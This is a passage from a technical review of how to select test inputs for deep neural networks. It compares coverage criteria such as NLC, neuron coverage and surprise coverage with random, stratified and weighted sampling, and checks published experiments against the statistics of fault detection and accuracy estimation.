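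NLC also has no upper bound, so a tester can't convert it to a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Counting targets avoids all three problems. The critics see them as trade-offs for NLC's continuous scale and lack of settings, but think a continuous criterion without these flaws might be possible.

They also object to adding up the absolute covariances, because very different patterns can give the same total. In one of their examples, neuron 1 varies with neuron 2, and neuron 2 with neuron 3. In another, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, but their covariance is twice as large. If every neuron has a variance of 4, the absolute entries of the covariance matrix add up to 16 in both cases.

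A more serious problem is that the score can fall when a test set covers more combinations of neuron values, as the two-neuron layer from the start of this section shows. When A and B are both 1 for one input and both 0 for the other, their variances and covariance are all 0.25, so the layer scores 0.25. Adding inputs that produce the two missing combinations leaves the variances at 0.25 but reduces the covariance to 0, which halves the score to 0.125.

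The critics suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead. In the two-neuron example, it correctly rises from 0 to 0.0625 when the missing combinations are added. They acknowledge that it is slower to compute and would not fix NLC's basic faults. It would also be hard to use with a small labelling budget, because the determinant is 0 unless there are more inputs than neurons. With 200 inputs and a layer of 512 neurons, every subset would score 0.

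Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper addresses the missing upper bound. They argue that network coverage isn't simply analogous to code coverage, and that full coverage under the older criteria doesn't mean testers have explored all of a network's behaviour. They advise developers to raise NLC as far as they can, which is reasonable advice for generating tests but includes no criterion for stopping.

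### Choosing inputs by NLC

Some of these flaws matter less for selection. All candidate subsets have the same size, so the score doesn't need to rise as a set grows. A program can also apply the original formula to each complete subset, so the order of the inputs doesn't affect the score.

However, the 63% guarantee for additional ordering doesn't hold for NLC, because adding an input can lower NLC, and an input can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. A single input always has a variance of 0, so the first choice is arbitrary. If that input has an activation of +10, adding one with an activation of −10 raises the variance from 0 to 100, although the second input would have added nothing if chosen first.

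Variance also favours extremes. With a budget of four, two inputs at +10 and two at −10 score 100, while inputs at +10, +5, −5 and −10 score only 62.5, even though the first subset is two pairs of duplicates when measured by this neuron alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe the same weakness in standard deviation, which can be higher for two tight groups far apart than for a set in which every input is different.

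The critics also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total NLC in every case, because the sum doesn't adjust for layers with larger outputs. If this is the output layer, as it appears to be, selecting for NLC would mostly favor inputs with extreme class scores. Those scores often belong to confident predictions, which are usually right. The critics recommend reporting each layer separately, but one subset may then score higher on one layer and lower on another, so the team would still have to decide which layer matters more.

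### Ranking test sets by assumed variety

The critics also reject the noisy-copies experiment because it depends on people agreeing which test set is more varied. Variety might mean differences in pixels, features or the network's activations, and two images that look the same to a person can produce very different activations. The critics add that even a varied set can have low coverage if it consists of unusual cases and leaves ordinary behaviour untested.

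They offer two counterexamples. In the first, they compared the average distribution of activations in the full CIFAR-10 test set with that in sets of noisy copies of 100 images. The divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was about 0.00006 when the 100 images were chosen at random and 0.011 when they all came from one cluster of similar images. In the second, they divided the test set into 40 clusters and formed a subset by taking one image from each.

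These results are weaker than they look. A random sample of 100 images should have roughly the same average activations as the full set even if it is less varied, just as 100 random people have roughly the same average height as a whole city. It is still reasonable to think 10,000 different photographs contain more variety than noisy copies of 100. But the critics are right that more variety doesn't make them a better test set.

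The critics make a similar objection to an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues made adversarial changes to 1,000 test images without changing the model's predictions. Yuan and colleagues argued that a good criterion should score the altered images below the full test set, since they cause no new errors. NLC did so in every case, while NBC, SNAC and distance-based surprise coverage mostly failed to. The critics reply that such changes push images towards the boundary between classes, where a later version of the model might fail. They tested this on 101 networks with deliberately introduced faults. The altered images exposed 46 of them and the originals 44. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result makes it doubtful that they are worse.

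The critics recommend comparing criteria on nested test sets, where each set contains the previous one, or by how well each criterion helps testers find real or deliberately introduced faults. Neither comparison requires deciding in advance which of two unrelated test sets is more varied.

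## The case for random sampling

Random sampling gives every input in the pool the same chance of selection, so it does not depend on an assumption about where a network's errors lie, as coverage, uncertainty and diversity scores do. It has no thresholds or buckets to set and requires neither the network's activations nor its output probabilities. It also takes almost no time. When Zhang and colleagues selected 200 inputs in each of the seven or eight settings for a dataset, random selection took 0.06 seconds on average, neuron coverage took 44 seconds and KMNC took just over an hour.

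A team can also draw a random sample before finishing the model, then use the same labels to test every later version, as long as nobody trains or tunes a model on them. A subset chosen to cover one network's neurons may cover the next network's much less well.

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) recommends random testing as a first step because it is easy to use and scales well. In its experiment, 10,000 random variations on each of 1,000 test inputs exposed problems for 194 of the inputs in one network and 178 in another. The experiment generated new inputs, so it is only indirect evidence about selecting tests from a fixed pool.

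Another argument for random sampling is that, if the pool reflects real use, the sample contains each kind of error about as often as users will meet it. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) argue that developers expect a neural network to get some inputs wrong and that a single wrong answer hardly helps them debug it, so testers should measure how often the model fails in its intended setting. A team that wants examples for retraining, or that fears a rare but dangerous error, has good reason to disagree.

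### How much random samples vary

Suppose a pool has n inputs, of which k are faults, and the team labels N of them at random. The number of faults it finds, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

P(X = x) = choose(k, x) × choose(n − k, N − x) / choose(n, N)

Here choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. With p = k/n as the pool's error rate,

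expected faults = N × p

standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × (n − N)/(n − 1))

The last factor appears because no input can be drawn twice. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) notes that this makes the result less variable than it would be with replacement. The factor falls to 0 when the team labels the whole pool.

A tester who randomly selects 500 inputs from a pool of 10,000 with an error rate of 21.3% would expect to find 500 × 0.213 = 106.5 faults. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives this error rate for random selection from one set of digit images. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.213 × 0.787 × 9,500/9,999), or about 9. Dividing by 500 gives an expected FDR of 21.3% and a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of random samples would have an FDR between 17.8% and 24.8%.

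Suppose another method finds 112 faults, an FDR of 22.4%. Nearly three in ten random samples would find at least as many, so a lead of about one percentage point in a single run is very weak evidence that the method works.

Comparing the rival method with just one random sample adds to the uncertainty, because that sample's FDR also varies by chance. The difference in FDR between two random samples has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using the whole pool's error rate as the baseline, since they usually have labels for the whole pool. Averaging over many pools also makes small gains easier to detect. The average FDR of random samples from 20 separate pools like this one has a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so an average lead of one point would be hard to attribute to luck.

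### Estimating accuracy

A model's accuracy on a subset is 1 minus the FDR, so the two have the same spread. A random sample's accuracy equals the pool's accuracy on average, making it an unbiased estimate. The team can also estimate the likely error from the sample itself. If 110 of 500 random inputs are faults, the estimated accuracy is 78%, give or take 3.5 points at 95% confidence.

At an error rate of 21.3%, the standard deviation of the estimate is 5.8 points with 50 labels, 2.9 with 200 and 1.8 with 500. Halving it requires roughly four times as many labels. The size of the pool hardly matters. 500 labels from a million inputs would be almost as informative as 500 from 10,000. Li and colleagues warn against the common belief that any sample of more than 30 is large enough. With 30 labels at this error rate, the standard deviation would be 7.5 points.

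A subset chosen for another purpose loses this guarantee. Let πᵢ be the chance that input i ends up in the subset, and let zᵢ be 1 if the model misclassifies it and 0 otherwise. Then

expected FDR(S) = (1/N) × sum over all i in T of πᵢ × zᵢ

Under random sampling, every input in the pool has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate is an unbiased estimate of the pool's. Ranking by uncertainty makes inputs the model gets wrong more likely to be selected, so the sample overstates the error rate. Coverage-guided selection favours inputs that activate new neurons, and nobody knows in advance whether the model gets those inputs wrong more or less often than others.

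Zhang and colleagues found that subsets chosen by neuron coverage can contain too many faults or too few to be representative. For one digit classifier, the subsets contained an average of 12.75 faults, when a representative number would have been about 4. For one film review classifier, they contained an average of 0.75 instead of about 18, so a model with 85% accuracy looked almost perfect.

### Correcting an uneven sample

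A team can favour likely faults and still get an unbiased estimate if it knows how much it favoured each input. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compare several ways of doing this. In weighted sampling, each draw picks input i with probability dᵢ, which is higher for inputs that look risky. Each fault then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated error rate = (1/(n × N)) × sum over the drawn inputs of zᵢ / dᵢ

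Suppose dᵢ is proportional to 1 minus the top probability, and this difference averages 0.1 across the pool. A fault with a top probability of 0.5 then counts as a fifth of a fault, and one with a top probability of 0.99 counts as ten faults. With 200 labels, one fault of the second kind raises the estimated error rate by five percentage points. Weighted estimates can therefore jump when the sample includes a confident error.

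Stratified sampling is less exposed to this. It divides the pool into groups, samples at random within each, and weights each group's result by its share of the pool. Say the model is unsure about 1,000 inputs and wrong on half of them, and confident about the other 9,000 and wrong on 2%. The true error rate is 6.8%. With 100 labels for each group, the team expects to find 50 faults in the first and 2 in the second. The raw FDR of 26% is far too high, but the weighted figure is right:

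0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%

The team finds about 52 faults, compared with 14 from a plain random sample of 200, and the standard deviation of its estimate is 1.3 points instead of 1.8.

Guerriero and colleagues tested these methods on nine image classifiers and two steering models. The table shows the average number of faults found with 200 labels when the model's confidence guided the selection. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

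| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Stratified | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Weighted | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |

Stratified and weighted sampling estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling in most comparisons, although weighted sampling did significantly worse on CIFAR-100 in this setup. This seriously weakens the case for plain random sampling, because a team can often find many more faults and still get a sound estimate.

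Stratified sampling can do worse than random sampling when the groups don't match the errors. Li and colleagues also tried stratifying by confidence, giving 20% of the labels to the most confident 80% of the pool and 40% each to the next 10% and the last 10%. With well-trained digit models, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard deviation) was 20–38% of that for random sampling. With models trained on data in which two digits had swapped labels, it was 2.9 to 3.8 times that for random sampling. An increase of about this size would be expected if confidence revealed nothing about errors, because a fifth of the labels would determine four-fifths of the estimate. The variance would then be 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of a random sample.

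Weighting can't correct the bias in ordinary coverage-guided selection, because additional ordering gives most inputs no chance of being selected. A team could instead label all the coverage-chosen inputs, label a random sample of the rest of the pool, and combine the results. If 200 chosen inputs contain 60 faults and 300 random inputs from the other 9,800 contain 63 (21%), the estimated error rate for the whole pool is (60 + 0.21 × 9,800)/10,000, or 21.2%.

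### Subsets built to resemble the pool

Li and colleagues' own proposal, cross-entropy sampling (CES), tries to beat random sampling by making the subset look like the pool from inside the network. It divides the output range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections. With P_T(i, j) and P_S(i, j) again standing for the shares of the pool and the subset in section j of neuron i, and m for the number of neurons in the layer, CES tries to minimise

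CE(T, S) = −(1/m) × sum over neurons i and sections j of P_T(i, j) × log P_S(i, j)

The method starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that gives the lowest cross-entropy, and repeats until it reaches the budget.

Li and colleagues point out that if every combination of sections were equally common in the pool, minimising the cross-entropy would spread the subset over as many combinations as possible, as coverage-guided selection does. In real pools, some combinations are more common than others, so a subset that treats them all equally over-represents the rare ones.

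In 20 experiments on digits, photographs and steering, the variance with CES was 37.5% to 70.8% of the variance with random sampling. CES therefore needed about half as many labels for the same precision. The reduction in labels was smallest, about 30%, for a digit model with 98.7% accuracy.

Later studies were less favourable to CES. Hu and colleagues found that it could do worse than random selection, depending on the layer. Guerriero and colleagues found that for one of three CIFAR-100 models, CES was no more accurate with 800 labels than with 50, whereas random sampling was most accurate at 800 for every model. An error that doesn't shrink with more labels suggests bias. Li and colleagues describe CES as unbiased, but their argument requires the subset to match the pool across all neurons jointly, while CES matches each neuron separately and only approximately.

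Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 30 settings and budgets of 50 to 200. PACE (in the table below) groups similar inputs and samples from each group. DeepEST, the method from *Operation is the hardest teacher*, selects inputs that are likely to fail and then corrects the estimate.

| Method | Average error of the accuracy estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.87 |
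| Geometric diversity | 2.19 |
| PACE | 3.29 |
| CES | 5.08 |
| DeepReduce | 7.07 |
| KMNC | 8.49 |
| Neuron coverage | 15.46 |
| DeepEST | 17.15 |

None of the four methods designed for estimation (PACE, CES, DeepReduce and DeepEST) beat random sampling on average. The comparison is probably unfair to DeepEST, because Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy directly from the selected inputs, apparently without the correction that DeepEST relies on. Geometric diversity did beat random sampling on one review classifier with budgets of 500 to 1,000, where its average error was 0.44 points, compared with 1.29 for random sampling.

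DeepReduce did much worse here than in Zhou and colleagues' own tests, but those used larger subsets. Its average error in those tests was 0.62 points. A random sample of similar size, 750 of 10,000 inputs, would be off by an average of about 0.4 points for a model that is 98% accurate and 0.8 points for one that is 90% accurate, so DeepReduce was not clearly better than random sampling.

In *Can test input selection methods for deep neural network guarantee test diversity?*, Zhao, Mu and colleagues (2022) found no guarantee that selected subsets preserve variety, according to Aghababaeyan and colleagues.

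### When errors are rare

Random sampling is weakest when the model is very accurate. According to *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023), people then spend most of their effort labelling inputs that the model got right. If the model gets 1% of 10,000 inputs wrong, the pool has 100 faults. A random sample of 500 inputs contains five of them on average, and the other 495 labels only confirm correct answers. About 36% of random samples of 100 inputs would contain no faults. A team that drew such a sample could conclude only that the error rate is probably below 3%.

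The accuracy estimate suffers too, although less visibly. With 500 labels, its standard deviation is only 0.43 percentage points, but that is nearly half the error rate. The team could be confident that the model is at least 97% accurate, but could not reliably distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 1.5%.

Random selection also finds few faults in real models that are highly accurate. One of Hu and colleagues' digit networks misclassified 113 of 10,000 images. With 1,000 labels, random selection found about 14 of these faults (12%) and DeepGini found about 107 (95%). Zhang and colleagues tested a malware detector with an accuracy of 99.23%, selecting an average of 125 inputs. Random selection found an average of 0.25 faults and DeepGini found 36.

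Whether this matters depends on how much finding a fault is worth. At an error rate of 1%, random sampling takes an average of 100 labels to find one fault. If a fault is worth only 20 times the cost of a label, as in the earlier example of when to stop labelling, random sampling loses money from the start, unless the team also needs the accuracy estimate.

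## Does higher coverage go with more faults?

When errors are rare, the model gets most of a random sample right, so a team has good reason to look for a better way to select tests. Coverage-guided selection can find more faults than random sampling only if the model fails more often on inputs that add coverage than on the rest of the pool. Software testers worked out the mathematics of this condition long before anyone measured neuron coverage. Researchers have since checked it on neural networks by measuring whether test sets with higher coverage contain more errors.

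### Partition testing

Partition testing divides all possible inputs into cells and tests some inputs from each cell. For example, a cell might contain every input that takes the same path through a program. If the inputs in each cell either all failed or all passed, one test per cell would be enough. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review two decades of research on partition testing and note that such uniform cells are very unusual in practice.

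In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing, using the same number of tests for each. Partition testing was only slightly better, though many testers had expected it to win easily. They concluded that random testing would probably find faults with less effort when dividing up the inputs took a lot of work.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used a formal model to study when each method wins. Suppose cell i contains a share wᵢ of the pool, and the model misclassifies a share θᵢ of the inputs in that cell. If a team tests nᵢ inputs from each cell and N in total, then

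expected faults with partition testing = sum over cells of nᵢ × θᵢ

expected faults with random testing = N × sum over cells of wᵢ × θᵢ

difference = sum over cells of (nᵢ − N × wᵢ) × θᵢ

The bracket is the number of extra tests a cell gets compared with an average random sample. The brackets add up to zero, because every extra test in one cell is a test taken from another. Partition testing therefore finds more faults on average only if the extra tests tend to go to cells with higher error rates.

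Coverage-guided selection over-represents rare cells, because once the team has chosen one input from a common cell, other inputs from that cell add no coverage. If a pool has 900 inputs in a common cell and 100 in a rare one, and the team can label two, it will choose one from each.

| Error rate in common cell | Error rate in rare cell | Expected FDR, one input from each cell | Expected FDR, two random inputs |
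|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 0% | 5% | 9% |

Covering both cells doubles the fault detection rate in the first case and nearly halves it in the last.

Weyuker and Jeng measured success by the chance of finding at least one fault, which gives partition testing a small additional advantage. They proved that if all cells are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing does at least as well as random testing wherever the errors are. For example, if one cell of 500 inputs has an error rate of 28% and another of the same size has no errors, testing one input from each has a 28% chance of revealing a fault, compared with 26% for two random inputs, although the expected number of faults found is 0.28 either way.

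*On the relationship between partition and random testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) generalised some of these results. This led to the proportional sampling strategy, which draws tests from each cell in proportion to its size. Chen and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, this is the only form of partition testing that beats random testing regardless of where the errors are. With ten labels for the pool in the table, proportional sampling would take nine inputs from the common cell and one from the rare cell. In the first case, it would have an 81% chance of finding a fault, compared with 78% for random testing, and the same expected number of faults. Coverage-guided selection deliberately departs from these proportions, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

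*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong. Gutjahr (1999) pointed out that testers don't know the error rates in advance, and showed that partition testing does better in comparisons that allow for this uncertainty. Suppose each of the two cells above is equally likely to have an error rate of 0% or 40%, independently of the other. One input from each cell has a 36% chance of revealing a fault, compared with 34% for two random inputs, which come from the same cell half the time. Spreading tests out under this kind of uncertainty therefore improves the chance of finding at least one fault, but not the expected number of faults, which is 0.4 for both methods.

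This theory assumes that each input belongs to exactly one cell, which is true of surprise coverage because each input falls into one bucket. Kim and colleagues found that models were less accurate on more surprising inputs, and the high-surprise buckets usually contain few inputs. Choosing one input per bucket should therefore find more faults than random selection, but fewer than choosing the most surprising inputs.

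The theory fits neuron coverage less well, because one input covers many neurons. A tester could treat each distinct coverage profile as a cell, but under a fine-grained criterion nearly every input would get its own cell. There is also less reason to expect errors in the rare cells. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to an unusually thick pen stroke even though the network classifies the image correctly.

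### Why test sets must be the same size

Larger test sets usually have higher coverage and contain more faults. An experimenter who compares sets of different sizes will therefore find a strong correlation even if coverage reveals nothing about errors. Consider four sets:

| Set | Size | Coverage | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40% | 11 |
| B | 100 | 42% | 9 |
| C | 1,000 | 60% | 101 |
| D | 1,000 | 62% | 99 |

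Across all four sets, the correlation between coverage and faults is 0.99. But when sets are the same size, as they would be for a team with a fixed labelling budget, the one with higher coverage has fewer faults.

Comparing only sets of the same size removes this problem, but other differences between the sets can still mislead. If one set contains more adversarial images than another, it will contain more errors because the experimenter added them. A correlation between coverage and errors then shows that adversarial images produce unusual activations, but the inputs that cause ordinary errors may not produce them.

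### Results on generated inputs

Generated tests make the role of coverage hard to isolate, because the program that alters the images is often designed to cause errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage has received credit for errors that these alterations cause. Fine criteria divide a network's possible behaviour into many small regions. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial images were spread throughout these regions, while natural images were very sparse. A search that makes adversarial changes can therefore find errors in almost any region, whether or not coverage guides it. According to Guo and colleagues, the study found no significant correlation on natural inputs between misclassification rates and criteria based on neuron outputs.

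Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage to see what else changed. They used two standard attacks, Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent, which alter an image until the model gets it wrong. They added to each attack a term that penalises uneven activation within a layer, so that the altered image activates more neurons. By varying the settings on eight models, they produced 2,095 test sets of about 100 images each, more than 200,000 images in total.

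They correlated neuron coverage with the attack's success rate, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the model's predictions were spread across the classes. The table shows how many of the 64 correlations for each property were strongly positive or negative.

| Property | Strongly positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of predictions | 3 | 21 |

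Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising neuron coverage is likely to make tests worse at finding defects, but their results are much better evidence that there is no dependable positive link. The 33 negative results seem to include weak correlations. If so, they are about half of the total, as one would expect if coverage and attack success were unrelated. The evidence that coverage makes images less natural is stronger, with 44 negative results out of 64.

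The experiment also made each attack pursue two goals at once, so increasing coverage could make the attack less effective at causing errors. Selecting from a fixed pool avoids this trade-off because the images already exist. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation, not a causal effect, and that they aren't calling neuron coverage useless. They warn against making it the objective when generating tests.

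Yan and colleagues (2020) studied whether coverage helps to improve a model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work with an additional dataset of satellite images and a larger network. The procedure was as follows:

1. Split the training data into several parts.
2. Alter the images in one part, for example by rotating or blurring them.
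3. Add the altered images that the model misclassifies and that raise coverage to the training data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other parts, so that each new training set contains the previous one and has at least as much coverage.
5. Retrain the original model on each set and measure its quality, mainly by how it handles adversarial images.

None of the quality measures rose or fell steadily as coverage increased. The sets with more coverage also contained more training images, so either could have explained a rise in quality. The result is more convincing because even the two together did not produce steady improvement.

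Yang and colleagues then compared misclassified images that raised coverage with misclassified images that didn't. Models retrained on the images that raised coverage were not significantly better on any of 11 measures, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. This doesn't prove the two kinds are equally useful, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The published procedure also doesn't fix the number of images of each kind. Few images raise coverage once it is nearly saturated, so the models retrained on images that didn't raise coverage may have been retrained on more images.

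Gradient-based attacks, which use the model's parameters to decide how to change an image, caused significantly more errors than coverage-guided generation. But retraining on those attacks did not fix the errors that coverage-guided generation had found, and it made the models significantly less accurate on the coverage-guided images. The two methods therefore seem to expose different weaknesses. Yang and colleagues did not make the same alterations without coverage guidance, so this difference may have little to do with coverage.

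*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares the coverage of the original test set with measures of robustness, such as how much an input can change before the model's prediction does. Guo and colleagues describe the correlation as weak, and report that Zheng and colleagues (2024) found no strong positive correlation between coverage and fairness. Neither result helps much in deciding which inputs to label. Robustness is a property of the model, so it stays the same whichever subset of the pool a team selects.

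### Results on subsets of a fixed pool

The most relevant correlation study for test selection is the 2021 paper by Aghababaeyan and colleagues. They used six combinations of image dataset and network, with accuracies between 83% and 88%. For each combination, they drew 60 random subsets of each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images). For each size, they calculated the rank correlation between the subsets' scores and the number of faults in them. They counted each cluster of similar misclassified images as one fault.

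This gave 30 correlations for each measure. The table shows how many were positive and statistically significant.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of image features | 10 |
| KMNC(1,000) | 5 |
| TKNC(3) | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 |
| NAC(0.1) | 2 |
| NBC | 2 |
| SNAC | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 |

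Of the 210 correlations between coverage and faults, 18 were positive and significant. Chance alone would produce about five, so some criteria may be weakly related to faults, but not consistently. For example, the correlation for NBC on one digit network was −0.30 with subsets of 100 images and 0.32 with subsets of 200.

Counting significant results makes the contrast look sharper than it is. With 60 subsets, a correlation must be at least about 0.25 to be significant. For the network trained on clothing images, KMNC's correlations at the five sizes ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, but only two of the five were significant. Across four networks (this one, both digit networks and the simpler of the two CIFAR-10 networks), the average correlation was about 0.12 for KMNC and 0.31 for geometric diversity. Even 0.31 is modest, corresponding to less than a tenth of the variation in the subsets' ranks.

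The clusters may also favour geometric diversity, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to group the misclassified images. A subset with varied features would therefore tend to include more clusters. They checked for a related problem by clustering the whole test set, including correctly classified images. Subsets that covered more of these clusters did not contain significantly more faults in any of eight tests. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a bias from using the same features for both purposes.

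In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the number of misclassified images. Geometric diversity therefore seems to predict how many different faults a subset contains, but not how often the model is wrong. These results give no reason to prefer either measure to random selection if every misclassified input counts as a fault.

The test also made any link between neuron coverage and faults hard to detect. Feng and colleagues saturated neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 with only 22 well-chosen digit images. At a threshold of 0.1, random subsets of 100 or more images probably activated nearly every neuron that the pool could activate. If the subsets all have almost the same coverage, coverage can't explain why some contain more faults.

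This problem also affects the other criteria, but less severely. Random subsets of the same size tend to have similar coverage, while a subset chosen to maximise coverage may have far higher coverage than any of them. A weak correlation among random subsets makes a large benefit from coverage less likely, but it can't show how many faults the highest-coverage subset would contain. Aghababaeyan and colleagues did not test selection in this study.

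They also found no correlation between coverage and diversity. By contrast, Guo and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues compared equal-sized sets and found that neuron coverage and KMNC rose as the sets included more classes, especially when there were few classes to begin with. The two findings are compatible because a random subset of 100 images from a ten-class pool will almost always contain all ten classes, and neuron coverage may be lower when a class is missing but not vary with finer differences.

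### Sets built with different shares of errors

Some researchers use labels to build sets of equal size with different proportions of errors, then measure whether coverage rises with the proportion of errors. Yan and colleagues (2024) did this with adversarial images. Guo and colleagues report that surprise coverage rose with the proportion of errors, while coverage based on neuron outputs did not. Wang and colleagues (2024) also found surprise coverage more informative than neuron-based criteria, using natural errors.

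These results are the best support for coverage, and its defenders can fairly say that critics should not judge every criterion by the failures of neuron coverage. Partition testing theory also gives a reason to expect surprise coverage to do better.

Results from other studies differ. When Xie and colleagues replaced correctly classified images with natural errors, distance-based surprise coverage hardly changed, although it changed more with adversarial images. Neuron coverage and KMNC rose with the number of natural errors, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. Distance-based surprise coverage was also the only criterion with no significant positive correlation in the study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues.

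Differences in settings may explain some of this disagreement. Surprise coverage depends on the chosen layer, the upper bound and the number of buckets, and Guo and colleagues note that the choice of layer affects the results of coverage studies. The range of error rates across test sets also matters, because a wider range makes a weak relationship easier to detect. If a pool has an error rate of 14%, the error rates of random subsets of 100 inputs have a standard deviation of only about 3.5 percentage points. An experimenter who builds the sets by hand can vary the error rate much more.

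A result from such sets can still be useful for selection. Suppose a pool has 50 errors and 950 correctly classified inputs, and that 60% of the errors but only 20% of the correct inputs would add coverage to the current subset. Of the 220 inputs that add coverage, 30 are errors, or about 14%, compared with 5% of the whole pool. If natural errors add coverage more often than correct inputs, choosing inputs that add coverage should help. The advantage may disappear as the subset grows, because errors may then reach no more uncovered targets than other inputs do.

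Studies that measured errors in other ways have not found a reliable link either. In a 2025 study described by Guo and colleagues, Zhou and co-authors altered inputs in ways that should not change the correct answer, then measured how often the model's prediction changed. Some coverage criteria correlated with this rate, but the results varied with the size of the test set, the type of alteration and the dataset. Jahangirova and a co-author (2020) compared coverage with mutation testing, which makes small changes to a model and checks whether the tests detect them. Mutation testing responded more strongly to errors than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy did.

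### Coverage as a measure of adequacy

Another defence of coverage is that it was originally meant to measure adequacy, meaning whether a test set has exercised everything it should, and not to predict failures. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* describes the buckets of surprise coverage as test requirements for a test set to cover. On this view, a set that leaves many targets uncovered is incomplete even if it contains plenty of errors, and a weak correlation with faults isn't a reason to reject the criterion.

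Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work by Inozemtseva that found no strong correlation between code coverage and the ability to detect defects in ordinary software. Developers still widely use code coverage to find lines that no test has run.

The argument is weaker for neural networks, because an uncovered neuron doesn't mark a clear gap in testing the way an unexecuted line of code does. Li and colleagues, who proposed cross-entropy sampling, are sceptical of structural criteria for finding bugs in neural networks.

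Adequacy is also a better reason to collect new tests than to choose which existing ones to label. For instance, a team might conclude from low coverage that its pool lacks night-time photographs. But a team that can label only 200 tests wants to find errors, estimate accuracy or improve the model, and covering more targets helps only if it serves one of those goals.

Guo and colleagues suggest basing criteria on the goals of testing instead of the network's structure, for example by covering regions of the input space where the model has low confidence. Such a criterion would have a clearer connection to errors, but that connection would come from information that uncertainty scores already use.

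## Does coverage-guided selection find more faults than random sampling?

Researchers can test this directly by using a coverage criterion to choose inputs from a fixed pool, looking up their labels and counting the faults. Some order the whole pool and report the APFD, which is about 50% for a random order. Others choose a fixed share of the pool and compare its FDR with that of a random sample. Choosing a fixed share is closer to what a team with a fixed budget does, but the largest experiment ordered the whole pool.

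On average, coverage-guided selection finds about as many faults as random sampling, but the results vary widely. The same criterion can find twice as many faults as random sampling in one setting and half as many in another.

| Study | Networks and data | Pool | Inputs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | LeNet-5 on MNIST digits | 10,000 ordinary images, with and without 39,705 adversarial ones | Whole pool, in order |
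| Weiss and Tonella | Four tasks, 100 trained models for each | Ordinary inputs, with and without an equal number of corrupted ones | Whole pool, in order |
| Huang and colleagues | Eight combinations of network and image dataset | Images altered by rotation, blur and similar changes | 5% to 20% of the pool |
| *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* | Four networks, two image datasets | Adversarial images | Most of the pool |

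### Odd scores in the DeepGini study

Feng and colleagues also tested other networks, but their detailed results are for LeNet-5 on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The coverage scores below are for additional ordering.

| Method | APFD, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.984 |
| Surprise coverage (both versions) | 0.658 |
| SNAC(0) | 0.639 |
| NBC(0) | 0.638 |
| KMNC(1,000) | 0.599 |
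| NAC(0.75) | 0.384 |
| TKNC(1) | 0.023 |

At face value, most of these criteria do better than a random order, while NAC does worse and TKNC far worse, but several of the scores are hard to believe.

The rescaled APFD has a simple meaning: it is the chance that a randomly chosen fault comes before a randomly chosen correct input. For a random order of n inputs with k faults, it averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

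√((n + 1) / (12 × k × (n − k)))

With 10,000 images and 100 faults, the standard deviation is about 0.029. TKNC's 0.023 is more than 16 standard deviations below 0.5, so the program can't have put tied images in random order.

One possible explanation is that the program ordered only the 86 images that TKNC needs to reach saturation, and counted every other fault as found last. The score would then be roughly the share of faults among those 86 images. For example, if three of 120 misclassified images were in this group, the score would be about 3/120, or 0.025. The explanation also fits TKNC's score of 0.001 on the pool with adversarial images. That pool had about 40,000 faults, so the score corresponds to about 40 faults, which could all be among the 55 to 96 images (depending on k) after which TKNC saturated. But it doesn't explain why surprise coverage, which also saturates early, scored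 about 0.5 on the same pool. Feng and colleagues released their code, which could be used to check this explanation.

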